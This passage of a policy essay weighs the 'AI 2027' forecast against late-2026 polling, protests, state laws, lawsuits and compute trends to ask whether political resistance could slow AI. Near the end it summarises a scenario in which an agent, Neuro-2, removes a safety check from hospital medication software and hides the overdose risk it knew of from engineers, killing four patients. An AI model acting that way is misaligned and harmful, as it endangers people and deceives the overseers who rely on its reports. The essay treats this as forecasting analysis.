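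- In October, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). That gives −15%.
- A recent Pew survey found 52% more concerned than excited and only 9% more excited than concerned, which gives −43%.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared the Pew survey with four others and explained much of the difference in their results. Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it, which left few people on the positive side. All five surveys still found more negative than positive views. The scenario's −35% falls within the surveys' range, but so would almost any moderately negative number.

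The poll also measures opinion of AI in general, while "AI 2027" forecasts approval of one company, OpenBrain, in July 2027. People can fear AI and still like the chatbot they use. YouGov found that ChatGPT's score for general likability was +22.4 among Americans who had heard of it, about twice the average for AI brands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did worse. In Verasight's April survey, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), 18% viewed him favorably and 28% unfavorably, while 31% weren't familiar with him. In "AI 2027" only 15% have no opinion of OpenBrain. No real AI company seems to have become the national villain that "AI 2027" depicts by mid-2027, though the leading company would be far more conspicuous if it announced that it had built AGI.

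The trend does resemble the one in "AI 2027". In the Quinnipiac University poll, the share who expected more harm than good from AI had risen from 44% to 55% in a year, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities had risen from 56% to 70%. Three-quarters thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A second Quinnipiac University poll with the same title, released on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

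### Do people care enough to act?

People can dislike AI without voting on it, and reality is much further from the story on voting than on dislike. In the slowdown ending, AI tops Gallup's list of the country's most important problems for the first time, at 20%. In Gallup's actual *Most Important Problem* poll in the fall of 2026, computers and technology stood at 1%, the government at 26% and inflation at 17%, so 20% would not have put AI first.

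A summer poll suggests why widespread worry about AI produces little pressure. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked it among their top two issues. The danger may feel remote. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to cut jobs in general, while only 30% of people with jobs were concerned about their own.

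This could change quickly. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey that Gizmodo covered, but it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. The story's 20% also follows a leak about a system that appears to be out of control, and nothing that dramatic had happened by December 2026. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, on the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters estimated that 11.7% would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028. That is more than ten times the current level, though an earlier Metaculus estimate was 19.3%.

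The protests have also been small. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that a rally by the campaign group PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on November 21, 2026, and that hundreds marched in London on December 5. The larger protest was about a tenth the size of the Washington protest in "AI 2027".

Relations between the state and the AI companies have changed faster than public opinion. In April 2026, 27 of the 53 "AI 2027" predictions in an independent tracker were listed as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Most predictions about AI's abilities were late, but several about security and government were early, including those about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. One person maintains the tracker and judges each prediction, so the totals are only a rough guide.

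The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies also provoked a reaction that the story lacks. In "AI 2027", the Defense Department begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, and the company announces the deal quietly. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier in spring 2026, demonstrators protested, Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports. After a first attempt to reassure the public about the contract failed, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon for more safeguards. Safeguards in a military contract wouldn't slow research, but public opinion was pressuring the company directly, without going through an Oversight Committee like the one in the story.

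## Do the scenarios underrate political resistance?

Critics expect many events that "AI 2027" leaves out, and some of them could slow AI down. How much these events would matter depends on whether they affect the work inside AI companies and on how fast that work goes.

### Does a smooth story run too fast?

One objection to "AI 2027", raised in April 2025, the month it appeared, is that AI will probably develop more slowly than the scenario describes, even if each step in it is reasonable. The scenario was built step by step, and people who plan a renovation this way usually finish late, because every step looks likely to go well but something goes wrong. A war over Taiwan, tariffs on chips, a scandal at a leading company or strict regulation could each interrupt AI development. A hardware breakthrough could speed it up, but by less than the worst surprises could slow it down.

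The best reply is that a story without obstacles can still be the most likely single story. Suppose there is an 80% chance that something delays AI, split evenly among eight possible causes. The story with no delay then has a 20% chance, while each of the others has a 10% chance. It is also four times as likely to be wrong as right, and one of the scenario's authors conceded that the team could have signaled this more strongly. The reply justifies the choice of story, but it gives no reason to think political obstacles in particular will fail.

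The critic who raised the objection also expected little from Congress, and offered an even-money bet that it would pass no law seriously addressing existential risk from AI within 30 months. That period ends in October 2027, the month of the committee vote in "AI 2027".

### Do slow institutions matter inside an AI company?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, and then people and organizations have to change their habits to use them. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them.

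Safety concerns slow the riskiest uses further. One AI tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration often enforce caution in such uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to continue. If they are right, existing rules and ordinary caution already delay AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, so its opponents don't need to win a major vote to slow it there.

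Kokotajlo's team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may be careful, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. More importantly, the story in "AI 2027" depends on only three early adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and adopt their own models at once. Rules on medical devices or hiring software don't apply to that internal use.

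This is a good answer for the intelligence explosion, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor on hospitals or factories. They care more about those because they think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. They also doubt that AI can improve itself into superintelligence inside a lab, since they expect it to need feedback from the real world.

The two teams published their points of agreement in Asterisk in November 2025, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. That agreement may not have lasted, since Kokotajlo's team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during training. So even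 the team that expects slow change wanted oversight of AI development as well as of products.

Narayanan and Kapoor are no more hopeful about Congress than Kokotajlo's team is. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they blame "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" for Washington's weakness at ordinary policymaking. They point out that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. This tempts a president to act alone, for example through the Defense Production Act.

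Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defenses of hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. But they warn that if policymakers neglect these defenses, events will force them into harsher and less effective restrictions. Their warning suggests that a weak Congress could be followed by a sudden clampdown, a possibility that "too slow, too divided" leaves out.

### Are the obstacles technical or political?

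Trent Kannegieter's criticism of "Situational Awareness" in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) is mostly technical. He argued that language models could not reason, that high-quality public training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. He thought researchers might solve these problems, but not by 2027.

The claim about reasoning looks weaker now than when it was made. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

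The one legal obstacle Kannegieter named was copyright. If courts ruled that training on protected work was not fair use, companies could lose much of their data. So far the courts have made training more expensive without stopping it. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges found fair use in June 2025, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. That is a large payment, but a leading AI company can afford it and keep training.

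### How much difference would a slower takeoff make?

The table below shows how much the politics depends on speed. It applies the range that Kokotajlo's team gave, up to five times slower or faster, to the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, and each row keeps the scenario's starting date of March 2027. This is an illustration, because the team's range covered all of 2027.

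| Speed compared with the story | Time to superintelligence | Date reached | Federal elections on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | about 2 months | May 2027 | none |
| As written | 9 months | December 2027 | none |
| Half the speed | 18 months | September 2028 | none |
| One-fifth of the speed | 45 months | December 2030 | 2028 and 2030 |

Even if the takeoff ran at half the speed in the story, superintelligence would arrive before the presidential election in November 2028. The takeoff would have to run about 2.2 times slower to reach the election, and about 2.4 times slower to reach the inauguration in January 2029. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year for the takeoff, with wide error margins. A one-year takeoff would end in March 2028, also too early for the election to matter.

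At one-fifth of the speed, voters would choose a new president and Congress in 2028, and both would then have nearly two years to act. The Congress elected in November 2030 would take office a few weeks too late. People would also have almost four years to see AI take over work, instead of nine months.

More time helps the opponents of AI, but it also gives a Chinese company that is two months behind longer to catch up, which could make American officials more afraid to slow down. Resistance may also grow strongest after technical problems have already slowed AI down. In one version of the "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a shortage of good data stalls progress, and a backlash follows by 2029 after openly available systems fuel cyberattacks.

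### Is resistance growing?

Opposition to data centers has had the most visible effect. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all the earlier months it had studied combined. That August, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center, and St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium. But the $98 billion includes projects that were only delayed, and a developer can take a rejected project to another town.

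Some states have passed laws on frontier AI itself. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The British institute in "AI 2027" gets no such information from OpenBrain. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law, the RAISE Act. But neither law limits how fast a company can develop AI, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. President Trump also signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

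More ambitious proposals would apply directly to the intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would cover work that a company never releases, which most AI laws do not.

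Opponents have also gone to court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. They don't need to know about a particular secret model, because they object to frontier development as a whole. But they are asking for an extraordinary order under a law meant for routine business disputes, so their chances look poor.

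### Has any of this slowed the frontier?

There is little sign of it. The same November 2026 METR report found that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The supply of hardware was also growing fast. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the sixfold growth of 2023 but still faster than most industries ever grow. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them.

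We can't tell from these figures how much faster AI would have moved without opposition. They also reflect old decisions, since companies ordered the chips and got the permits for today's data centers a year or more ago. A steady trend is also a poor guide to the effect of future laws, because a ban on large training runs wouldn't change the trend until it took effect, but could then change it greatly.

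The signs of resistance are just as hard to extrapolate. Most bills in Congress never become law, and judges dismiss many ambitious lawsuits. Americans could grow much angrier about AI by 2030 without winning any limits on its development. A better sign of a slowdown would be a frontier company postponing a training run because a government ordered it to.

### Does rivalry with China override public opinion?

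Vice President JD Vance had read "AI 2027", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The White House in "AI 2027" reasons in much the same way. But Vance didn't rule out a pause, and his doubt was about the US pausing without China.

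Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 also fit the scenario, though less closely. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Within three weeks he had signed the White House Accord and set up a task force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Then on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

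So Trump became more willing to talk about risk as public worry grew, but rivalry with China limited what he would accept. This is a weaker claim than saying that rivalry overrides public opinion. It's also hard to know how much of the limit is due to China, since a president who dislikes regulation anyway would probably say similar things.

A critic whom the AI Futures Project paid to look for weaknesses in "AI 2040" thinks forecasters give the rivalry between the United States and China far too much weight. On this view, AI will disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them as social media companies did, Democrats fear the power of owners such as Elon Musk, and China's leaders fear losing control of their own population. Both governments would then have domestic reasons to be careful. The critic adds that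 Americans spent much of the Cold War fighting over civil rights and Vietnam, and never raced against the Soviet Union as hard as a united country could have.

However, the Cold War is a mixed example. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, in the middle of those conflicts, so turmoil at home didn't prevent an arms race. The Vietnam War was also partly a product of the rivalry. The critic also shares Futerman's worry that predicting a race helps cause one.

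Kokotajlo sympathized with the criticisms but denied that his team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically. He argued that AI models already affect the real world by speeding up research at the companies that build them, and that this is probably the most important kind of effect. If that research produces superintelligence within months, the domestic disruption the critic expects may come too late.

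Fear of China doesn't always favor faster development. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believed superintelligence was a few years away could justify almost anything to win, including nationalizing the labs or banning certain large models. Kokotajlo's team calls the joint American and Chinese delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* "plausible enough to aim for".

### What would a fatal accident change?

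In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld rewrites "AI 2027" with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. The companies need money to keep up, so they release powerful agents sooner. In May or June 2027, a hospital network asks one of these agents, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its maker, NeuroMorph, discovers that Neuro-2 knew about the overdose risk and didn't tell the engineers.

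People are already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws the product and raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their frontier models (the files that make up a trained model) for national security tests. Congress also provides $1.5 billion for safety research.

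The race continues anyway, and OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, as in "AI 2027". Veld deliberately kept the original timeline to study other changes, so this shouldn't count as evidence that regulation fails. But the law itself is believable. Legislators respond to deaths with testing and funding, and the bill doesn't require any company to stop.

The deaths have more effect in October, after a whistleblower leaks the evidence against Agent-4. Veld thinks the accident and the job losses would have prepared the public and the government to respond more forcefully. The president orders tests of Agent-4 and then tells OpenBrain to shut it down, without a committee vote. But the president gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival company, which continues development.

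The pause comes only at the end of 2027, after an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data center and nuclear threats from Russia and China. The United States and China then sign a treaty that shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months of 2028. Foreign governments and the AI systems advising them do far more than American voters to bring about the pause. Kokotajlo found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took it seriously because similar upheavals often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. Veld had also assumed that the American government would react somewhat more competently than it does in "AI 2027".
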